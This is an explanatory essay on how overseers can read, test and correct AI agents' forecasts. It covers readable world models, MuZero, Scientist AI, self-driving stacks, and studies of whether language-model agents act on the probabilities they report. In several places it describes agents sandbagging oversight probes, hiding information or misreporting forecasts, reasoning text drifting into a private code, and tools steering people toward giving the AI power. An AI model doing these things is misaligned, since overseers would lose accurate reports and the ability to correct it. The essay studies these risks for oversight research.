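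To choose a move, MuZero simulates many sequences of actions inside this model and concentrates on the promising ones. It is more likely to take actions it has simulated more often. During training, the model predicts rewards, values and action probabilities for five steps along actions the agent actually took, and is penalized for errors. Training does not require the model's hidden state to match the real state of the environment. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games.

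A policy with no explicit model is the simplest of the three designs. It takes an observation and returns an action without first simulating the future.

| What an overseer can do | Planner with a readable model | MuZero | Policy with no explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read forecasts of later states | Yes | No | No |
| Read forecasts of later rewards | Yes | Yes | At most a single total |
| Read the actions it may take next | Yes | Yes | Only the immediate one |
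| Correct a fact about the future and get a new plan | Yes | No | No |
| Change the objective without retraining | Yes, if the model forecasts what the new objective needs | Not in general | Only if it accepts goals as inputs |

### Predicting only what the task needs

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the idea behind models like MuZero's. Many planning methods judge a state by repeating one calculation, called a Bellman update:

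```
update for state s  =  average of [ reward + γ × v(next state) ]
```

The function v gives a value to each state, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The average covers the actions that a policy might take and the next states that the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every combination of a policy and a value function from those sets.

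A value-equivalent model can be wrong about every event. Suppose the hospital robot has a model that forecasts a third condition, a crowded corridor, on every trip:

| Model | Clear (4 min) | Crowded (8 min) | Blocked (12 min) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 0% | 50% | 8 min |
| Value equivalent | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8 min |

Both models lead the robot to take the corridor, and the false one is simpler. But an overseer who read the false model would conclude that the robot never gets stuck. If the hospital then counted each blocked trip as 10 extra minutes, because staff have to free the robot, the corridor should count as 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 13 minutes. The robot would still calculate 8 minutes from the false model and keep choosing the corridor over the lift.

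A model that must be right about both the average time and the share of blocked trips has no such freedom, because only the true probabilities satisfy both requirements. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as designers add policies and value functions, the set of acceptable models shrinks until it contains at most the true one. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, a model of what follows each action has 360 free numbers. Matching the updates for four suitably different policies and five independent value functions leaves up to 200 of these numbers undetermined, and matching ten independent value functions leaves none.

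The case for value equivalence resembles the case for decision-focused learning. A small model cannot predict everything, and Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible can miss a model that would have been exactly right for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents it as a strength that value-equivalent models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Ignoring them makes the models hard to oversee, because anything the designers left out of the reward counts as unrelated.

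### Planners and model errors

MuZero's model is not reliably value equivalent either. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on each of two small control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions would really earn. The errors were larger when the actions came from policies less like the one that had collected the training data.

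Planners are prone to the optimizer's curse, but MuZero is partly protected by the way it decides which action to simulate next:

```
search score  =  Q + c × prior × √(all simulations) / (1 + simulations of this action)
```

Q is the average value found for the action so far, the prior is the probability that the policy network gives it, and c is about 1.25. Suppose action A has a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0.5, while action B has a prior of 0.01 and the model would wrongly value it at 0.8. If the first 50 simulations all try A, its score is 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 7.07/51, or about 0.66. If untried actions start with a Q of 0, the score for B is 1.25 × 0.01 × 7.07, or about 0.09. The search therefore chooses A again, and the model's mistaken value for B still hasn't affected it.

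It would also miss B if the 0.8 were correct. He and colleagues therefore conclude that planning with the model can improve on the existing policy only to a limited extent. In their tests, however, agents played substantially better with planning than with the policy network alone.

How much an agent relies on its planner also affects oversight. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to using the policy network alone. Even if people could read such an agent's forecasts, correcting them might change very few of its actions.

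### Foreseeing what an agent will do

An agent's plans may also help people foresee its behaviour. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto marked squares. They trained four kinds of agent by reinforcement learning, which shapes behaviour by rewarding good results. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a world model. DRC has no world model, but it plays better with more time to compute, which suggests that it plans internally. IMPALA has no world model and does not appear to plan.

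The researchers then trained separate networks to predict each agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Given only the current position and action, the network predicted MuZero's actions correctly 40% of the time. Adding the sequence of moves that MuZero had simulated most often raised this to 87%. If errors are independent across actions, accuracy per action rose from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, while the neuron activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

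Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Plans helped with this prediction too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because the blue square did not affect the reward and the networks did not represent it.

The researchers also ran DRC and IMPALA inside an accurate learned world model and watched what they did. These simulated runs predicted both actions and events better than the planners' own plans did. An overseer with a good enough simulator can therefore predict much of a monolithic agent's behavior without redesigning the agent.

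The results changed when the researchers used worse world models: a much smaller model, an environment that ignored a quarter of the agent's actions, and one that showed the character slightly out of place. Plans generally held up better than simulations for predicting actions, but neither was consistently better for predicting events. An agent can follow a plan built on false expectations, so the plan may still help predict what the agent will do even when it is wrong about what will happen as a result.

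For this experiment, Chung and colleagues modified MuZero by giving it a world model that predicts the visible board, and trained the model to reproduce every feature, including the blue square. The 87% is therefore evidence for readable models, not for the hidden ones in the original MuZero. Reproducing every feature did not make the agents play Sokoban worse, and the new model worked better than MuZero's original network, probably because predicting the board gave it more to learn from. But Sokoban has a small board, and Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that planning with forecasts of every pixel is impractical in large problems.

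Readable forecasts also exposed the model's mistakes. In one example from the smaller model, a box passed through a wall and the blue square disappeared. Anyone who knows the game would notice the box, but people would miss the square unless they were looking for it.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

A capable agent may have learned how the world works even if nobody gave it a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an overseer can reconstruct such knowledge from the agent's choices alone, under these assumptions:

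- The environment has a finite number of states, it is possible to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them stay the same.
- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- The agent accepts goals made up of subgoals, such as "reach the lift, then press the button, then reach the ward". For every goal with up to n subgoals in sequence, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

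The method uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose an overseer wants to know how often a robot slips on a ramp. She gives it this goal, for some number k:

- press the green button now, then climb the ramp 100 times and slip at most k times; or
- press the red button now, then climb the ramp 100 times and slip more than k times.

The overseer only needs to see which button the robot chooses, so the robot doesn't have to climb the ramp. When k is 0, a capable robot presses red, since it would almost certainly slip at least once. When k is 100, it presses green. If it would slip 30% of the time, it switches from red to green when k is about 30, and the overseer estimates the probability as 30/100. She then repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

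An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late. It can't be far off, because choosing a much less likely option would break the guarantee on its success rate. If δ is 0.1, it can choose wrongly only while the likelier option has a probability below about 53%. For a true probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that:

```
error  ≤  √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or succeeds more often. Quadrupling the length of the goals roughly halves the error. With p at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points when n is 100 and within about 2 points when n is 1,000. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if, on very long goals, it does nearly as well as its δ allows.

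Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption, but the recovered probabilities still had low average error.

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent may choose the left door because it is more likely than the right door to lead straight to the lift. The choice is the same whether the probabilities are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%, so we cannot infer either probability from it.

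*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize and to environments they see only in part. It also shows that the agent need not be competent at such a wide range of goals. An agent that randomizes might press green 60% of the time and red 40%, so the overseer needs to know these probabilities or estimate them from repeated trials. Cifuentes proves that when δ is 0.1, the agent must favour the likelier option once that option's probability is above about 56%. The estimate is therefore less precise than for an agent that does not randomize, but its error still goes to zero as the goals get longer, provided δ is below one half.

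These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that an agent's behaviour does not reveal its goal or its planning method, because here the overseer supplies the goals and assumes that the agent is good at achieving them. An auditor who sees only a shop's orders does not supply the goals and has no basis for that assumption.

### Recoverable but not readable

Even if a general agent already contains a world model, a designer may still need to build a separate one, partly because recovering the agent's model quickly becomes impractical. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe each situation, there are about a billion states and roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ probabilities. The overseer also needs names for the states before she can write goals about them, so recovery does not give her the readable vocabulary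 she would want from a separate model.

Recovery works worst for rare events, which often matter most for safety. Suppose an action has a 0.001 probability of causing a fire. With n at 1,000 and δ at 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0015, so the overseer's estimate could be anything from zero to 0.0025.

The recovered model may also have no role in the agent's decisions. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An overseer who finds a wrong probability can correct her copy of the model, but the agent will act as before. The method assumes that the agent tries as hard on test questions as elsewhere. If it deliberately chose badly on those questions, the overseer would recover a false model.

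The theorem weakens the argument that a policy with no explicit model avoids the difficulty of learning how the world works. If an agent must learn this anyway to handle long and varied goals, building an explicit model may add less work than it seems to. In small environments, engineers could also audit an agent by comparing the probabilities recovered from its policy with those in its official world model.

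### A predictor that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to separate prediction from action more completely. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggest that it could help scientists with research, let developers check what AI agents propose to do, and help people build more capable AI safely.

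Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

1. **Label the data.** A newspaper's statement that a bridge is safe becomes "the newspaper stated that the bridge is safe". Whether the bridge is safe is a separate question, to which the predictor assigns a probability. This is meant to stop the predictor from simply repeating what people say, or from picking up their goals.
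2. **Train on fixed data.** The predictor learns to estimate how likely each statement is, given the data. Training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers.
3. **Check before release.** Ordinary software puts questions to the predictor and decides what to do with the answers. It withholds an answer, or blocks an action, if the predicted risk of harm is too high.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of a serious outage at 0.1% without the patch and 1% with it. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). Here the increase is ln(0.01/0.99) − ln(0.001/0.999), or about 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block the patch. *AI Safety* treats the predictor as one safeguard among several, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

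In the earlier example of the newspaper and the bank, rewarding accuracy favoured the 99% forecast that made the bank fail. Scientist AI is not trained with that reward. The predictor would forecast what happens if the newspaper publishes 5% and if it publishes 99%. Either figure would come true if published, so the surrounding software would choose between them using a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one.

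The safety argument is about predictors that might mislead people in pursuit of a hidden goal. Causing a major disaster would usually take many false answers that fit together, and very few possible predictors would give them by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound of the form:

```
P(training produces a dangerous predictor)  ≤  C × R
```

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training loss, before training makes any of them more likely. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, but the bound offers little protection if either argument is wrong. The paper also sets out requirements for labelling the data but does not provide a finished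 algorithm.

The argument does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or the safety of agents built around the predictor. This is a large gap for a system that checks other agents. If the data contain too little about some danger, an honest, well-trained predictor can still approve a harmful action.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven approaches to AI safety and judge that Scientist AI avoids four of the seven failure modes they consider, including deception by a system that only pretends to share human goals. Their main objection is that companies would have a strong incentive not to use such systems, which they expect to be substantially less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future. They also warn that goal-directed behaviour might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and that even a system that only answers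 questions could manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry about emergence by arguing that nothing in the training steers the predictor towards particular outcomes. This is a reasonable argument about emergence, but it does not address the expected gap in capability.

### Tools and agents

The dispute predates Scientist AI. In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, while the user does the driving. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool, as distinct from an agent, which would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

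The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outperform tools, partly because they do not have to wait for people. If human review takes up half the time of each decision, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed. Reviewers may also stop improving the decisions. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans went from choosing most moves to mainly preparing openings, because their interventions had started to lose games.

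The essay also argues that acting makes a system better at predicting. A system that can choose its own experiments learns faster than one that has to accept whatever data it receives. And since an agent can always choose to only answer questions, the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

That last claim is true of the best possible agent, but training may not produce that agent. The claim also compares only performance and ignores whether people can check the forecasts. The essay argues mostly against requiring human approval, which separation does not need. A modular agent can act within milliseconds and still record the forecast behind each action, so people can score the forecasts later and correct the model. Choosing experiments does not require a monolithic agent either. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that a system can use a predictor's probabilities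 to design experiments.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, raises a different problem. If someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, that plan may be to let the AI itself act, because it may be the most effective resource available. A predictor that only estimates the results of plans from another source doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't search for plans. That source may still propose giving the AI more power, but people can reject such a plan if they can see what it involves.

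People checking a forecast may miss a problem with a plan if the forecast omits what matters. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits Stuart Armstrong with the point that a tool's summary may leave out a plan's most important drawback. Planning makes omissions worse. Suppose a hospital robot's model forecasts delivery times and blockages but not noise, and a route through a ward of sleeping patients is five seconds faster. The planner will choose that route every night, even if all the model's forecasts are correct.

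A readable model does not prevent this, but it lets people notice that the model doesn't forecast noise. Engineers can then add that forecast and give it a weight in the objective. They can also train the model to predict everything it observes, as Chung and colleagues did, so that it has some information about quantities nobody has yet thought to include in the reward.

### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars can choose a modular design, in which one component identifies objects, another forecasts their movements, a planner chooses a path and a controller steers. Suppose the forecasting component assigns a 2% chance that a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road in the next two seconds. Engineers can check such forecasts against what pedestrians did, and can make the car more cautious by lowering the probability at which it brakes.

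The list can also discard useful information. The camera may show that the pedestrian is looking at her phone and shifting her weight forward, but the list may have no place for these details. They can then affect the planner's decision only if the forecasting component uses them to raise the probability it sends to the planner.

An end-to-end network, like those that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing, can use any information in the images. Engineers can test how such a car behaves around pedestrians. But if it fails to brake, the network may contain no forecast they could check to see whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or predicted that she would stay where she was.

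People can examine an end-to-end network by running it in a simulator, as Chung and colleagues did with the agents that had no world model. They warn that this may not suit self-driving, because the simulator has to predict the raw camera images the network would receive. Their results also suggest that an agent can behave differently in a poor simulator than in reality.

Waymo combines joint training with readable outputs. Embeddings can give its planner details that have no name, while its safety checks use the readable list of objects.

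| | Modular stack | End-to-end network | Joint training with readable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed details can reach the planner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers can score object forecasts | Yes | No | Yes, if the system outputs them |
| Deleting a pedestrian from the object list changes the proposed path | Yes | There is no list | Not if the planner uses only embeddings |
| The object list can stop a dangerous path | Yes, through the planner | No | Yes, if a safety check uses it |

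The last row shows why a design like Waymo's is more useful for oversight than it first appears. The readable outputs can determine whether the car is allowed to follow a proposed path even when they do not determine the path itself. How much protection this gives depends on whether the planner and the check make the same mistakes, a point Dung and Mai make about layers of AI safety in general. Suppose the planner misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the check misses one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10 million cases. If the check misses everyone the planner does, because both depend on the same faulty perception, both miss one in 10,000 and the check adds no protection. A check that uses a separately trained perception system, or different sensors, therefore gives more protection than one that relies on the planner's own list.

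Zhu describes a newer design, the world-action model, which learns to predict future observations and choose actions together. A car built this way might output a predicted video of the next few seconds along with its steering command. The video is more vivid than the readable outputs of earlier designs, but it is no more reliable as an explanation. The command depends on the video in only some architectures, and a convincing video is not evidence that the command depends on it.

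Good traffic forecasts are also not enough to show that a car is safe. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but engineers need to know what would happen to this car if visibility got worse, and whether the car would detect that it was outside the conditions they had tested it in. A designer can add forecasts about the car itself, such as the probability that its sensors will detect a pedestrian 50 metres away. Engineers can check that forecast by placing a dummy on a test track in fog and counting how often the car detects it.

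## Checking that an agent acts on the forecast it reports

An engineer can get a readable forecast from any agent built on a language model by asking for one. For example, the agent can state the probability that a patient is ill before it decides what to do about her. This number is the agent's reported belief. One network produces both the number and the action, even though the number looks like the output of a separate forecaster. The agent may choose the action without using the number, in which case correcting the number would not change the action, and reading it could mislead an overseer about why the agent acted.

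### Two tests that work for any objective

Checking whether an agent chose the best action given its reported forecast requires knowing its objective. An agent that orders tests for patients it gives a 10% chance of illness may be ignoring its forecast, or it may treat missing an illness as much worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that avoid this problem. The tester needs cases with known outcomes. For each case, she asks the model for a probability and then, in a separate conversation, for an action.

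The first test is that, among cases with the same reported belief, the agent's action should not help predict the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of illness and sends 50 of them for testing. Of those 50, 20 are ill (40%), compared with 10 of the other 50 (20%). The reports are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But if the model had no information beyond the 30% probability, its choice of patients would be effectively random, and illness would be about equally common in both groups. The model sent the sicker group for testing, so it had information that it left out of its reports.

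Yamin and colleagues measure the size of such a failure by how much the action improves a prediction of the outcome. In this example:

```
squared error, report only:        0.3 × 0.7                          =  0.21
squared error, report and action:  ½ × (0.4 × 0.6) + ½ × (0.2 × 0.8)  =  0.20
improvement:                       0.01 / 0.21                        ≈  4.8%
```

The second test is that choices should shift consistently as the reported belief rises. With two actions, the share of patients sent for testing should never fall. With three, the share of a middle option can rise and then fall, so the test gives each action a score for how much more it is worth when the patient is ill than when she is healthy. The average score should never fall as the reported probability rises. In this example, ruling out the illness scores 0, deferring the decision scores 0.5 and diagnosing the illness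 scores 1:

| Reported probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 40% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.875 |

The tester doesn't need to know the agent's real scores. A computer searches for scores that fit, excluding the case where every action gets the same score, since that would fit anything. The agent fails only if no other scores fit.

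### What a pass proves

Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some nearly rational decision maker that really holds the reported beliefs. Nearly rational decision makers include those that choose partly at random or favour a default action. A failure is strong evidence against the reports, because no nearly rational decision maker with those beliefs could act that way, whatever its objective. A pass means only that the tester found no evidence against the reports in the cases she used.

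A model can pass both tests while misreporting its forecasts, so an overseer also needs to check calibration. Suppose a model's estimates are well calibrated, but it halves each probability before reporting it and orders a diagnostic test whenever the original estimate is above 50%. It then orders the test for every patient with a reported probability above 25% and for no one else. The model passes because its action gives no information beyond the reported probability, and it orders more tests as that probability rises. An overseer would conclude that the model is very cautious about missing an illness, when it is actually understating the risk. A calibration check would expose this, because 60% of the patients given a 30% probability would be ill.

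Nor does a pass show that the report influenced the action, because both may come from an internal estimate.

### Results on clinical cases

Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They used 200 patients per task and asked each question five times. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but the failures differed greatly in size:

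| Model | Average improvement from adding the action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning thus left out about as much information as the model in the example with 100 patients. On the diabetes task, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed the statistical test even though adding its action improved the prediction by 0.00%, so failing the test is, on its own, little evidence that the problem matters. The worst task was heart disease, where adding the action improved the prediction by an average of 16.3%. Recalibrating the reports did not remove the extra information in the actions.

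The models did better on the second test. In nine combinations, choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. In six more, the results were compatible with choices never shifting the wrong way. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly failed.

A model can fail the first test without withholding information, because its reports vary from one conversation to the next. Suppose it usually rates some patients at 40% and others at 20%, but any single report may be 10 points off, so some patients from each group get a report of 30%. In the separate conversation about what to do, the model will still tend to favour testing those from the first group, so its actions will carry information that the reports lack. Averaging several reports for each patient would reduce this effect.

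### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder used many answers per case to deal with this noise in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026). They asked whether a single number for each case could predict how a model would answer a range of questions about it.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models assessed patients for chronic kidney disease, looked for the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecast which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case, a model gave three probability judgements and made 13 decisions. Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden "degree of belief" from the probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. These predictions can be accurate only if a model's answers about a case are consistent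 with each other.

For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models scored much lower, and coherence generally rose with capability. A single reported probability was also a good summary of the best models' beliefs, with more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other available answers combined.

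Smolin and Wilder also checked whether models acted at the right probability. Twelve of the decisions stated a threshold in one of three equivalent ways. For example, they told the model to screen a patient if her probability of disease was at least 33.3%, told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a needless screening, or offered it a bet that gained 2 points if she was ill and lost 1 if she was not. As with the monsoon farmers, the possible gain and loss determine the threshold, here one third. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they examined closely, changed its decision near the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice described another way. A measure based only on ranking would miss this error, because a model can rank patients sensibly by risk and still act at the wrong probability.

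In another experiment, the researchers had two of the models generate five passages of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which passage came before the answer. A single report is therefore noisy, and a probability from a fresh conversation may differ from the one the model would have given just before acting. Asking in the same conversation avoids this, but the question may change the action, which is why Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the action in separate conversations.

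Smolin and Wilder reran the first test of Yamin and colleagues, using the inferred belief instead of a single report. Highly capable models showed small violations, averaging below 5%, though on a different scale from the original test. This supports the idea that noise explains part of the earlier failures, but the test was also easier to pass because the inferred belief was based partly on the decisions themselves.

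### Information that does not reach the action

Other researchers look inside the network for the agent's beliefs. In October 2026, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved around a 9 × 9 grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They define the gap as the value an action loses compared with the best action under the agent's belief:

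```
belief–action gap  =  expected value of the best action, given the belief
                      − expected value of the chosen action, given the belief
```

Suppose an agent assigns an 80% chance to the key being on the left and a 20% chance to it being on the right, and finding the key is worth 1. Going left is worth 0.8 on average and going right is worth 0.2, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.6.

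The researchers inferred the agent's beliefs from the network's activations, not from anything the agent reported. They trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They inferred how much the agent valued each situation from its choices. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when they made the model act before reasoning and 0.268 when it acted after reasoning.

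This fall is weaker evidence than it looks. The probes' accuracy in identifying the agent's position dropped from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% afterwards, and a vaguer belief alone can shrink the gap. For example, if the key is equally likely to be on either side, both directions are worth 0.5 and neither choice has a gap. The inferred values are also doubtful, because before reasoning they predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four directions.

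Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and then walked into it. They also tracked 682 occasions when the model's preferred move changed during its reasoning. At least one of its six reports about its surroundings changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of them.

Agents can also fail to act on good information in games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games against an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. Probes of the models' activations estimated those probabilities more accurately than the models did when asked. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play.

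That percentage counts even tiny gains, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. Acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. The model played poorly partly because it strongly preferred whichever action was labeled "A".

Sobotka and colleagues had no access to GPT-5.4 mini's activations, so they used the model's stated estimates. Playing the best reply to those estimates would have raised the model's payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

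### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the models' strength. Okcu and colleagues studied a small model. Llama 4 Scout did worst on the first clinical test, and Smolin and Wilder found much more coherence in the strongest models they tested.

How closely an agent's actions match its forecast also depends on the task. One yes-or-no question followed by one decision is about the easiest case, and the results for GPT-5.4 mini suggest that adding a third action is enough to reopen a gap. Agents can also fail to adjust their behaviour when the stakes change. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a positive expected score only when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), or 91% for a penalty of 10.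 The models answered nearly every question even when the penalty was 100.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. When they let GPT-4o abstain, it did so on 57% of questions, mainly those on which its confidence was low. They also strengthened or weakened the internal signal of confidence in Gemma 3 27B, and its abstention rate moved between 7.0% and 66.5%, so confidence was a cause of its choices. Reported confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models they analysed, even after they accounted for the probabilities the models gave to their answers.

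Kumaran and colleagues told the models a confidence threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. Gemma barely responded to the first wording of the threshold instruction, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. In a business setting, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about contracts were approximately rational, given their own estimates of how likely they were to succeed.

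The meaning of a gap between an agent's beliefs and its actions also depends on how researchers measure the beliefs. Engineers train a probe to give the true answer, so it shows what information is available in the network, whether or not the network uses it. If the agent's action doesn't match the probe's estimate, the agent is wasting information, and knowing this helps people improve it. An overseer who reads the agent's reports needs to know whether its actions match those reports. They can match even when the actions are far from the probe's estimate, if the agent reports a poor estimate and acts on it consistently.

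When a strong model makes a single decision about a yes-or-no question, the probability it reports is usually a good guide to what it will do. The evidence for this is much weaker for small models, choices among several actions, and long tasks.

### Written reasoning as a record of the decision

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the text may contain a forecast, such as "about 30% likely, so order a test". People can read this text as a record of the decision, but it helps them oversee the agent only if it affects the action or at least accurately describes how the agent chose that action.

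In the grid world, the reasoning text strongly affected the model's choice of move. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning it had written for a different decision, it assigned a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that matched that reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. They also tested adding one sentence that said the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

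But the model wrote much of the text after choosing its move. Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning short at many points and made the model pick a move at each. Its preferred move typically stopped changing 49% of the way through. Where the text announced a decision, the model's preference had usually settled more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. Other 2026 studies found that reasoning models can settle on an answer long before they finish writing. An overseer who reads only the last few paragraphs may therefore be reading a justification written after the choice.

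Training on outcomes can make the model's text a less reliable record of the forecast it acts on. Reinforcement learning usually rewards everything the model wrote before a successful action. Suppose the model writes that illness is "30% likely" in one run and "5% likely" in another, orders the same test both times, and the patient turns out to be ill. Both runs get the same reward, so training makes both texts more likely without favouring the accurate number. Decision-focused learning has the same weakness when it leaves badly wrong travel times uncorrected because they select the right route.

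Over many rounds of training, the stated numbers may drift or become a private code for the action, which is a form of leakage. If the network learns to choose well without using the text, training on outcomes no longer pushes the text towards accuracy. Penalising reasoning that reviewers dislike can make this worse, because the model can score better by writing more acceptable text while choosing the same action.

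Penalising inaccurate forecasts separately, as the mixed loss does in decision-focused learning, is a partial remedy because it does not make the agent use the forecasts it reports.

### A decision rule that receives only the forecast

Designers can make the action depend on the forecast by having ordinary software choose the action. The language model reports a probability, and the software compares it with a written threshold. If the software receives nothing else about the case, its actions cannot contain information that the forecast lacks, so the system is guaranteed to pass the first test. With a single threshold, it also passes the second. People can change the threshold and know how the system will act on any given forecast.

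Wang and colleagues tried this by applying the correct threshold to each model's reported confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the average score of all ten models when penalties were high. Scaled for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

None of the ten systems scored as high as zero, which a system could have got by never answering. The decision rule was right, but the forecasts were too confident. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence and accuracy differed by about 50 percentage points on average. A chess experiment in *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) shows the same problem more clearly. A small Gemini model played a version of the game in which each side secretly chooses which piece the opponent must capture to win. Of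 the 62 times the model captured a piece it had given at least a 50% chance of being the right one, it was correct once. A decision rule using the same forecasts would have made the same captures.

A written rule also keeps the model from substituting its own priorities. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models tended to use their own preferences instead of the ones users specified.

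The drawback is losing any information that the model would have used but did not report. In the example with 100 patients, suppose a missed illness is four times as bad as doing a test, so testing is worthwhile when the probability of illness is above 25%.

| System | Tests | Missed illnesses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses 50 patients itself | 50 | 10 | 50 + 40 = 90 |
| Rule, with a forecast of 30% for everyone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
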